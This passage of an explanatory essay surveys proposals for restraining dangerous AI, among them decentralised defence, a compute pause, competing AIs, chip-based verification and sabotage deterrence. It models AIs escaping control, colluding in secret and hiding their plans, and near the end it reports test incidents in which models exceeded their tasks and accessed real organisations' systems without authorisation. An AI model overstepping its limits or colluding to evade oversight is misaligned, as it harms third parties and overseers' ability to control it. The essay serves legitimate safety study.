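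In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Buterin applies this argument to "plan C", which Alexander had defended. Under this plan, safety-minded companies race to build dangerous AI before anyone else, pause at the critical moment and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin borrows Alexander's older distinction between symmetric weapons, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones, which favour the good. Reasoned argument is asymmetric because it is easier to make a strong case for something true, whereas racing for a lead is symmetric because it works just as well for people who wrongly believe they are the good side. He also argues that if several laboratories followed the plan, each would come to see the others' progress as a threat (EconoTimes, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, 2026).

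His alternative is to spread defensive AI so widely that nobody has a decisive advantage. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which EconoTimes describes as physically splitting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) between several jurisdictions. No single organisation could then easily control the whole model.

Spreading AI capabilities also gives them to potential attackers. With ten times as many capable actors, a defence that blocked 90% of attacks would have to block 99% to keep the risk the same. Mowshowitz thinks AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before everyone can exploit them. Buterin's argument is strongest where the spread of AI improves defence faster than it adds attackers. That is more plausible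 for verified software, which anyone can copy in seconds, than for ventilation.

### Whether anyone builds defences beforehand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, doubts that any of this will exist when people need it. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs had caused, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid, governments neither stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in defences against the next pandemic.

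Buterin accepts that defences take deliberate effort: the ozone layer is recovering because countries signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because people funded them for decades. But in those cases the damage came slowly, and people acted after they had noticed it. His own work on pandemics partly supports Yudkowsky, because a civilisation that was good at preparing for plagues would have had a more reliable way to fund it. Balvi, an organisation that has funded ultraviolet lamps, cheap tests and open-source vaccines, exists because of an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, in 2021.

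One remedy is a better way to pay for things that help everyone. Under "deep funding", which Buterin helped to develop, human jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of cases, and the fund rewards projects according to the models whose answers best match the jurors'. This could make spending on defence fairer and harder to corrupt. But deep funding only divides up money already given, so it doesn't solve the problem of members who refuse to contribute.

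Liability could make people pay for defence out of self-interest. Buterin would hold the users and makers of AI liable, along with whoever owns or operates equipment, such as a laboratory or a data centre, that an AI hacks and uses to do something catastrophic. Every company with dangerous machinery would then have a reason to secure it in advance.

Unlike a destroyer, the owner is an ordinary business that wants to avoid losing money. Varian's analysis would favour a negligence rule, since an attacker might need only one badly secured laboratory. The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the disaster would be so large that no owner could pay for it. For the rule to work, courts would probably have to penalise smaller break-ins, or the law would have to require insurance. Buterin accepts that liability won't reach armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of a catastrophe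 caused by superintelligent AI.

### A pause button for the world's computers

The criticism that Buterin found most convincing is that there may not be enough time. People could build all these defences first if superintelligence were fifty years away, but if it is only five or six years away, somebody has to slow dangerous technology as well as accelerate the good kind. His reply to *AI 2027* partly answers this, since the AI that makes attacks possible so soon would also speed up defence. But designing a filter is much quicker than installing one in every building, so short timelines are a bigger problem for biological defence than for software.

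Buterin would support what he calls a soft pause if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of wartime effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

In the version Buterin describes in most detail, every piece of industrial AI hardware contains a secure chip that keeps it running only if it receives three cryptographic signatures each week. The signatures come from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures work for every device, so the bodies can't switch off one country's machines and leave another's on. Laptops and other consumer hardware are exempt. Buterin prefers this to legally ordering companies to shut down, because governments would be tempted to exempt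 their own armies from such an order.

This comes close to the central power that he wants to avoid. Because the machines need all three signatures, any one body can stop nearly all large-scale AI by doing nothing. If each body independently had a 5% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as blackmail or capture by a hostile government, the chance of an unjustified pause would be about 14% per year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that to under 1%, but a necessary pause would then need two bodies to agree.

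This power is narrow, however, because the three bodies could only stop everyone or no one, whereas a central suppressor could crush a lineage it disliked. They also couldn't use the chips to read anyone's data or give an ally an advantage. Whoever makes sure that every factory installs the chip has a more worrying power. Buterin suggests random inspections, but a country that refused them would have the only large computers still running during a pause. It would have to agree to inspections in advance, or somebody would have to be strong enough to make it comply. The scheme also relies on signatures that nobody can forge, and a pause would stop most of the AIs working on defence along with the dangerous ones.

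Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, and the pause deliberately exempts laptops. This limits how long the three bodies could matter and how long anyone has to finish the defences.

### Many AIs, or many people with AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, and the essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also favour a world of many AIs over one controlled by a single system. The basic argument is that if many people and companies build AIs, none becomes much stronger than the rest, and the others can resist any that turns bad. If a single AI ruled, there would be no remedy for a mistake in its values.

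Buterin finds this idea interesting, but he doubts that the balance would last. Ethereum has tried for years to stop any one program from running most of its network. The share of the largest program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. Many markets drift towards monopoly if nobody intervenes. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead very quickly, and once AIs are stronger than humans, he sees no force that could restore the balance. Even a stable balance would worry him, because humans might end up as the pets of several superintelligences instead of one.

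Buterin would rather keep AIs as tools that respond closely to people, and eventually connect them to human brains. In February 2026, ForkLog reported his criticism of a developer who had built an AI agent to earn money, improve itself and copy itself without human help. Buterin objected that the agent increased the distance between humans and AIs. He mainly wants to protect the variety of human communities, each with AI on its side. Air filters and verified code would still help if many AI lineages with their own goals shared the world, but he hopes people will not create such a world.

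## The case for AIs that jointly restrain a dangerous one

Many AI lineages with goals of their own might also protect the world from one another. If one lineage wants to prove theorems and another wants to build cathedrals, neither can pursue its goal once a third has conquered them both. They can combine against the attacker without sharing values, or even having good ones. If they do, they do the job of a central guardian without any one lineage having to rule the rest.

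Supporters of joint restraint accept Kokotajlo's point that societies stop murder by catching murderers, and would have the other lineages do the catching.

### Reciprocal accountability

The science-fiction writer David Brin has promoted this idea for years under the name "reciprocal accountability". *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (Brin, 2026) argues that competition, such as that between lawyers, businesses or scientists, is the only method that has ever tamed human predators. A lawyer earns a fee by finding flaws in the other side's case, and a scientist can make a career by refuting a rival. Brin wants AIs to have similar reasons to expose one another's faults.

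Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, sets three conditions:

- The most powerful AIs must be separate individuals. If one company or government controls them all, or if they have no clear boundaries, they can't be rivals.
- An AI that exposes a rival's faults must gain something by it, such as memory, processor time or access to resources in the physical world.
- An AI that grows and behaves well may reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, so that none gets too big for the others to compete with. Brin admits this part could be tricky.

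In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, also from 2023, he asks for AIs "of relatively equal competitive strength", each with a registered identity. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), by the time he published his book *AIlien Minds* in March 2026, he wanted every AI agent to have a unique digital licence, and wanted "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones on people's behalf.

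His evidence is the last two centuries, in which markets, democracy, science, courts and sports have been much better than hierarchies at finding errors. But human rivals are never very far apart in ability, whereas an AI might make a million copies of itself or double its intelligence within days.

These human contests also have referees. When a reader pointed out that competing AIs might start an arms race and would need rules, Brin (2026) agreed in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* that some entity has to make them, because every competitive system quickly fails without rules. Somebody would also have to decide whether an AI's accusation against its rival was true, and hand out the processor time. Brin therefore wants a small central power, just large enough to keep the competition fair.

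Brin expects AIs to divide themselves into independent units easily. The difficulty is keeping the units separate enough that they sincerely compete. He hopes that intelligent AIs will choose to do this because open societies have produced so much more than closed ones. He also thinks they may conclude from the absence of visible aliens that civilisations which concentrate power tend to stagnate. These reasons apply to an AI that cares about the success of civilisation as a whole, but one that expects to win everything for itself may not mind if civilisation produces less overall.

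### A shield whose parts distrust one another

Brin's examples mostly involve restraining cheats and bullies. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, applies the same principle to weapons that could end civilisation. They want to avoid both "small kills all", in which cheap technology lets a few people destroy everyone, and a world government powerful enough to prevent that. Such a government would attract people who want power, and even if good people ran it, others would try to capture it or blackmail its officials.

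Their alternative is a "multipolar active shield". An active shield is an automated defence that detects and fights dangerous machines, much as white blood cells fight an infection. The idea goes back to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In the multipolar version, many parties each run part of the shield, and the parts watch one another as well as everyone else. If one part uses force illegitimately, the rest combine to shut it down. Their book describes the parts as "mutually suspicious", and nobody has to assume that any of them is incorruptible.

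The shield would need sensors almost everywhere, because a small laboratory could make a biological weapon without the large, easily detected equipment that a nuclear programme needs. To protect privacy, the sensors would encrypt what they record and reveal it only if they detected something that everyone had agreed was dangerous. The book borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison to a bomb-sniffing dog, which alerts its handler to explosives in a bag but reveals nothing else about the contents. If the sensors detected an attack, robots would stop it under open-source rules that all parties had tested beforehand.

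This mutual suspicion works better against attacks than against leaks of private data. If one part of the shield attacks somebody, the others can see it, but they probably can't see it quietly passing private data to its owner, because the whole system is designed to keep that data hidden. Duettmann and colleagues hope cryptography will eventually solve this problem, but they call it the hard part.

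Getting the shield built may be harder still. Any country able to deploy a restrained shield could also deploy an unrestrained one. The US National Security Agency once had a prototype, ThinThread, that would have decrypted information about a person only if a judge found probable cause. The programme was cancelled, and the system that eventually replaced it had no such protections. A country that saw a rival about to deploy a shield might also attack first, for fear of being permanently at its mercy. The book proposes that all parties deploy together, which would require a way to verify that nobody had started early. It admits that it has no simple answer, and that the shield might itself turn out to be a permanent military takeover. It still argues for trying, because surveillance and robotic enforcement are probably coming anyway and it is better to have them with internal checks than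 without.

A later chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, extends the plan to AIs. It quotes Drexler's early suggestion that "AI systems can control AI systems", and a similar prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that many AIs would stop the occasional bad one, just as most people together contain a few criminals. The chapter compares this to the US Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against one another. It adds that each AI must be small compared with all the others combined, because one that grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

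### How strong the others must be

The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this condition. In the model, many AIs each work for different people, and each has a capability $x$ and some probability $p$ of going out of control. When one does, the others stop it if their combined strength $C$ is greater than its capability. Otherwise, the result is a catastrophe.

Whether AIs can jointly restrain a dangerous one depends on how the other AIs' capabilities combine. If they can't work together at all, only the strongest counts, which is called the best-shot rule. The others then can't restrain the most capable AI, because none of them is stronger. If every AI has a 5% chance of becoming dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 5% whether there are two AIs or a thousand. If more capable AIs are more likely to become dangerous, adding AIs raises the chance of catastrophe, because the strongest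 of a larger group is usually stronger.

If the AIs cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add. The most capable AI is still the only one that can get away with an attack, but it must now be stronger than all the others combined. Suppose each AI's capability is drawn independently and uniformly between zero and some maximum. With $n$ AIs, the chance that the strongest exceeds the sum of the rest is $1/(n-1)!$, which is one in six for four AIs and about one in 363,000 for ten. If the strongest has a 5% chance of becoming dangerous, a catastrophe would occur with ten AIs about once in seven million trials.

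Real cooperation would fall somewhere in between. The essay therefore adds a collaboration cost $c$, and lets the others choose how many of them, $M$, should join the fight:

$$C = a \times \max_M \frac{\text{sum of the } M \text{ strongest opponents' capabilities}}{M^{c}}$$

When $c = 0$, the capabilities add. When $c$ is 1 or more, helpers bring no net benefit, so the strongest opponent acts alone. The other new term, $a$, measures the asymmetry between escaping and catching. Escaping is easier when $a$ is less than 1, and catching is easier when it is more than 1.

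Suppose four AIs have capabilities of 10, 6, 5 and 4, and the strongest turns on the others.

| How the other three combine | Their combined strength | Can they stop an AI with capability 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest counts | 6 | No |
| Capabilities add fully | 15 | Yes |
| Collaboration cost $c = 0.5$ | 8.7 | No |
| Collaboration cost $c = 0.3$ | 10.8 | Yes |
| $c = 0.3$ and asymmetry $a = 0.8$ | 8.6 | No |

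In the last three rows, the best choice is for all three to join in. With no asymmetry, they win if $c$ is below about 0.37, but with $a = 0.8$, $c$ must be below about 0.17. The outcome can therefore depend on fairly small differences in how well AIs work together, and nobody knows how to predict those differences.

Large numbers can make up for poor cooperation, but the number needed rises steeply as cooperation worsens. To match an attacker ten times as capable as each of its members, a group of AIs needs ten members if they cooperate perfectly, about 27 if $c = 0.3$, 100 if $c = 0.5$, and 100,000 if $c = 0.8$.

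If attackers have a large enough advantage, having more AIs can increase the danger. With $c = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5$, the AI with capability 6 could also escape, because the other three would have a combined strength of only 5.5 against it. Two AIs could then each cause a catastrophe, and the world's safety would again depend on the worse one.

### Ten AIs or two hundred

Nobody knows the values of $p$, $c$ and $a$, so the essay chooses a range of plausible values for each and calculates the chance of catastrophe across all of them. It assumes that an AI's chance of turning, $p$, averages 5% but could be much higher, and that the collaboration cost, $c$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the asymmetry, $a$, probably favours the attacker, with a middle value of about 0.37, because an AI that plans to escape can hide its intentions until the best moment.

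The remaining assumption is about how much the AIs differ in capability. If each improvement multiplied an AI's capability, and improvements came at random times, the gaps between AIs would widen over time. The essay therefore runs the calculation for an early period and a later one. An AI near the top of the middle two-thirds is about seven times as capable as one near the bottom of that range in the early period, and about 560 times as capable in the later one.

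In the early period, with ten AIs, the chance of catastrophe is 15% or less with 95% confidence. With 200 AIs, it is almost certainly 1% or less. In the later period, the chance is still quite likely to be above 10%, even with 200 AIs. The essay concludes that having many AIs is a useful precaution while superhuman AI is new, but will probably become less useful, perhaps quickly.

These results come from the assumed ranges. At the pessimistic end, having ten AIs hardly helps, because under the same assumption about $p$, the chance of catastrophe from a single AI with nobody to restrain it would also be below about 15% with 95% confidence.

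In the four-AI example, three of the AIs could escape at the middle values of $c$ and $a$. If each has a 5% chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one of those three does is 14%, compared with 5% for a single AI. Even if the AIs were equally capable, it would take eight to stop one. The case for joint restraint therefore depends on having many AIs, or on making them much better at catching an attacker than the essay assumes. The early result for 200 AIs is encouraging, but there may never be 200 separate lineages, and the model doesn't account for whether its AIs are copies of one another.

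Brin's wish for AIs of similar strength makes more sense in this light. A rule that split up any AI that grew too large would keep the world in something like the early period. Somebody would also have to enforce that rule against the most powerful AI in the world, preferably before it became too strong for the others to restrain.

### Accomplices, bystanders and head starts

The essay leaves out the possibility that AIs hide their plans and help one another escape. Suppose the AI with capability 4, the weakest in the group and unable to escape alone, secretly sides with the AI with capability 10. Together they have 14, while the two loyal AIs have only 11 even if they cooperate perfectly, so the weakest AI's choice decides the result.

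An AI can also do damage by staying out of the fight. If the AI with capability 6 does nothing, the remaining two together have at most 9 and lose. Fighting is a burden, and every lineage would prefer the others to do it. If one member did all the work, as in Varian's additive case, the attacker would face a capability of at most 6. The model avoids this problem by assuming that every AI joins in whenever its help is useful.

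The essay also assumes that the AIs' capabilities are independent. If all lineages quickly learned of each advance, their capabilities would stay closer together than the essay predicts, which would help the defenders. If the leader could hold its rivals back, the gaps would be wider. A shared flaw in the AIs' values would be worse still, because the AIs meant to stop an attack might join it.

Even a strong and loyal coalition may form too late. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between the first AI that is able to seek power and a later one. They assume that the first will attack as soon as it can, to remove anyone who might stop it. The attacker wins if

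$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

where the lag is how far the later AI is behind. If preparing an attack takes about 30 days, preparing a defence takes three and the lag is 15, the attacker has only about a 0.3% chance of winning, given modest uncertainty about each figure. If the attack takes six days and the lag is 60, it is almost certain to win, because it can strike before its rival is ready to do anything. How long the AIs take to become dangerous makes no difference if it is the same for both. For a coalition, the defence time would include finding allies and agreeing on a plan, so lineages that wait for an attack before they organise are giving the attacker a head start.

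Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that many superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes over, there is a 10% chance that it will be friendly. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and people might have influence through alliances, as small countries do. Their judgement is tentative because the AIs might fight a long war in which humans were the civilian casualties. If such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI could be safer.

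If only a tenth of AIs were friendly to humans, they couldn't restrain the rest by force, so they would need allies with their own reasons to help. Such allies are easy to find if the attacker threatens every lineage. But a pathogen that kills people doesn't directly harm AIs, and a lineage that doesn't care about humans or depend on them might see no reason to help stop an attacker from using one.

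## The case for verified limits and containment agreed among rivals

Rivals could agree, before any attack, on what nobody may build or run, and then check that everyone complies. The parties would mostly be states, which have power over the companies, buildings and chips that AI depends on. States also have good reason to fear a pathogen, even if AIs do not.

A state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on ends up weaker and hardly safer, so few states would sign an agreement to limit AI without a way to check compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) work out how states could check AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. These include training the most advanced models and running them for large numbers of people. The scheme leaves out laptops and small clusters, which makes it less intrusive but also less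 protective, because an advanced model might be dangerous even when only a few copies are running.

### Checking a rival, step by step

First, everyone who owns a large cluster of chips declares, in confidence, where it is and what work it has done. The location is easier to disclose. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The record of work includes model weights and training code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so it would go into secured computers that release only a short answer, such as whether the work complied with the rules.

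Inspectors then need to know whether the declarations left out any chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that they stay there. Chips could later report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. Baker and colleagues also prefer counting chips to tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no storage space.

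The next step is to find out what the known clusters are doing. A cluster can do a limited amount of work in a month, so the verifier can check whether the declared jobs account for it. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the owner declares jobs that used 6.9 million. The verifier repeats a random sample of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and checks that the results match. Power meters and other sensors give a separate estimate of total use. If a forbidden training run would need at least two million chip-hours, the remaining 300,000 aren't enough for one. Real measurements have margins of error, so this method works much better against large violations than small ones.

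Once the verifier knows which models exist, it can test them. A rule could bar developers from releasing a model widely until tests show that it won't give many more people access to weapons of mass destruction. Some chips already have a security feature, Confidential Computing, that could keep both sides' secrets during the test. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the verifier supplies encrypted questions, and the hardware runs only a program that both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, though Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

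Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluating models is too immature to confirm many of the properties that matter, and better hardware wouldn't fix that. The rule itself could also be wrong. For example, a limit on training computation may not prevent the harm people are worried about.

Finally, the parties have to respond if something looks wrong. If the evidence is unclear, they can ask for an explanation, inspect more closely or demand that a cluster pause. After a serious breach, they can stop complying themselves, impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or, at the extreme, attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, similarly leaves punishment to states and reports serious cases to the UN Security Council.

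### The weakest link in the checking

Baker and colleagues break the whole task into four subgoals. The verifier must confirm that:

- declared work really happened as declared
- declared work followed the rules
- known clusters did no large-scale work that their owners left out
- nobody has a large cluster that they didn't declare

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. But a violator has to get past only one of the four checks, and will choose the one least likely to catch it. The regime's chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest check. If three of the checks would each catch a violator 99% of the time and the fourth only 40%, the regime catches about 40% of violators.

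The remedy is to cover each subgoal in several ways. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals by itself.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | Some versions common, but not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Needed development |
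| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, to compare with the declarations | Needed development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state's spies look for violations | Already in use for other weapons |

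A violation goes undetected only if every layer misses it. If three layers fail independently and each has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they will detect it 87.5% of the time. But if only one of those layers covers the fourth subgoal, the detection rate for the whole regime drops to 50%, and improving coverage of the other three subgoals does not raise it. States should therefore spend first on the subgoal with the poorest coverage, even if it is the hardest to improve.

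Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the three hardware layers until there is much more research. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most of the mechanisms they studied need years of work, but they are still hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If governments are frightened enough to admit inspectors, an inspector inside the building can do some of what a perfect sensor would do from outside.

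Any fixed limit also weakens over time, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips each year. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep a given capability out of reach forever. They would use it to watch the most advanced systems, so that defenders can understand a new ability and prepare for it before it spreads. On this view, verification gives defenders time to build the filters and secure software that Buterin wants.

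### Chips that enforce the rules

Checking deters only those who fear the consequences of being caught. An actor intent on destruction may not care, and a very powerful state may think it can resist punishment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could block a forbidden computation from running.

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign a statement about the work, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip. The processor would also need a software update every few months, and would accept only updates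 signed by the right parties. If those parties were several states, they could set rules together, such as requiring all of them to approve any large new training run.

To trust such a device, rivals would have to trust whoever made it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs could each make one guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99% chance with a batch of 5,000.

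Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc a veto over the others' AI. In the simplest version, every bloc could shut down much of the others' computing power by withholding a licence. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that go beyond existing models. They don't expect states to use these vetoes often, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to use one to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Buterin's soft pause couldn't be used against a single bloc in this way, because it would stop everyone at once.

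The effect of a veto depends on what it covers. If any bloc can veto a training run, the most cautious one sets the limit. But giving every bloc a veto over new safety rules lets the one most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are, so safety again depends on the least cautious member. Adding signatories makes it harder for one group to abuse the system but more likely that someone will block a rule the world needs. Voting by large majority would solve that problem, though the majority could then write rules aimed at a single rival.

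Another proposal is a balance-of-power guarantee, which would stop any state from getting too far ahead. Chips could block a developer from using a new model until it had shared the model with its rivals. The rivals would run it privately on their own secure chips, without being able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This is technically difficult without a trusted go-between, so Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would simply expect one another to share, perhaps for a fair price. Sharing would keep the rivals level, but it could leave them all depending on one lineage of models, and a hidden flaw in that lineage would affect them all.

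The leading state would probably prefer to promise only that its AI won't threaten other states' sovereignty, for example by making their nuclear deterrents useless. Such a promise would let it keep its lead and leave more room for different AI lineages. But nobody can list in advance every invention that might undermine a deterrent.

Aarne and Petrie model whether two blocs would keep to such an agreement. If one breaks it, the race restarts with that bloc ahead, but both then face a risk of catastrophe. They find that a 10% risk could be enough to keep both in if victory is worth one and a half times as much as the present balance and the first to break away has a 75% chance of winning. As a rough illustration, suppose the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, defeat 0 and catastrophe −1. Staying is then better than breaking away at a 10% risk, when breaking away is worth 0.91 on average,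 but not at a 5% risk, when it is worth 1.02. The agreement therefore depends on leaders believing that the danger is real.

Rules built into chips are harder to abandon suddenly than a promise to be inspected. But if one state secretly escaped the rules, its rivals might need a long time to remove them from their own chips, and it could use its veto to keep its rivals bound. Under an agreement based only on inspection, the others could respond as soon as they noticed. Aarne and Petrie conclude that inspection alone would probably be more stable. However, it would also do the least about a destroyer.

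### Threatened sabotage

Rivals may be able to restrain one another without a signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing to build superintelligence would leave its rivals facing either an AI that nobody controlled or a country with overwhelming power. The rivals would accept neither outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. States that expected this would see no gain in racing. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

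Hendrycks and colleagues list escalating responses, from spying through covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider conflict. Large data centres are easy targets, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

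Verification prevents conflict by showing a state that its rival is complying. MAIM works even if the rival would like to cheat, because cheating would achieve nothing. It needs no treaty or inspectors, but any one rival can disable a project it considers too dangerous, so the most alarmed state decides for everyone. This guards against a reckless developer, but one government's mistake could start a war.

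The main objection to MAIM is that states may not see the danger in time. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that nobody can mistake. Under MAIM, it has to strike before the superintelligence exists, based on what it can learn about research inside a rival's buildings. It may bomb an ordinary commercial data centre if it acts too early, and waiting for proof may leave it too late to stop the project. A government that expects its rivals to hesitate might decide to race after all.

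Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can make the situation clearer by announcing which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. The inspectors could be AI systems that examine a project on site and report only whether it is dangerous. A state that might otherwise be attacked by mistake has a good reason to let inspectors in. This answers much of the objection, but it makes the threat of sabotage rely on the same unfinished technology as a treaty. MAIM also wouldn't help much against a dangerous system small enough to run without a large data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and expect it to push states towards verification.

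### Containing a faulty system

An agreement can also limit what a system can do once it exists, in case it is faulty. The most important limit is probably on replication. Chips could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can run them, which would make the model much easier to shut down. Chip licences could also restrict how much computing power a system may use, and owners could cut off a faulty system by withdrawing the licences for its chips while other chips kept working.

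Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to users, but it would be too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a much larger training run. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, and it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

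These limits resemble the inner dyke in Brooks's island example, because a failure in one data centre would mostly harm its owner. But they don't stop knowledge from getting out, because a link that can carry text can also carry instructions for making a weapon. Containment therefore has to be combined with testing and control over what users can ask for.

Developers already use some of these measures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the security of model weights, sandboxes for training and testing, and monitoring of how staff use its models. But several sandboxes have failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access,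 but a setup error had left them with a real connection. All four tests came from the same outside partner, and this kind of shared failure makes several barriers much weaker than they look.

Preparing for an outside check helped Anthropic find the fourth of these cases. The company had found the other three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth, which dated from January 2026. It noticed this group in August while gathering material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

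In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected a model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident in August and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

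### What is operating now

As of December 2026, the checks are mostly voluntary arrangements between companies and the outsiders they let in. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December that each would hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

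METR's reviews of Anthropic give a better idea of what an outside check can achieve. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

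Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Both reviews contain findings that a company would not welcome, which is some evidence that they are more than a formality.

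In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR still can't provide an effective check on the company. METR is understaffed and has close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR's findings are useful, but a company with something terrible to hide could refuse it access.

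Even less is operating between governments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement mentions inspections or limits. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the channel was still only a concept in late September, and the two sides hadn't settled who decides what counts as a serious threat.

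According to a CNN story retold in the same article, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. A working channel might resolve such an error sooner. It would also make MAIM less dangerous, since a government could ask about a suspicious project before attacking it.

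A channel is useful only if somebody notices an incident soon enough for a report to help. Anthropic didn't find the January test failure until August. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's slower example, an AI needs about 30 days to prepare an attack, so a warning after seven months would arrive long after the attack began.

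## The case that some dangers need a central authority

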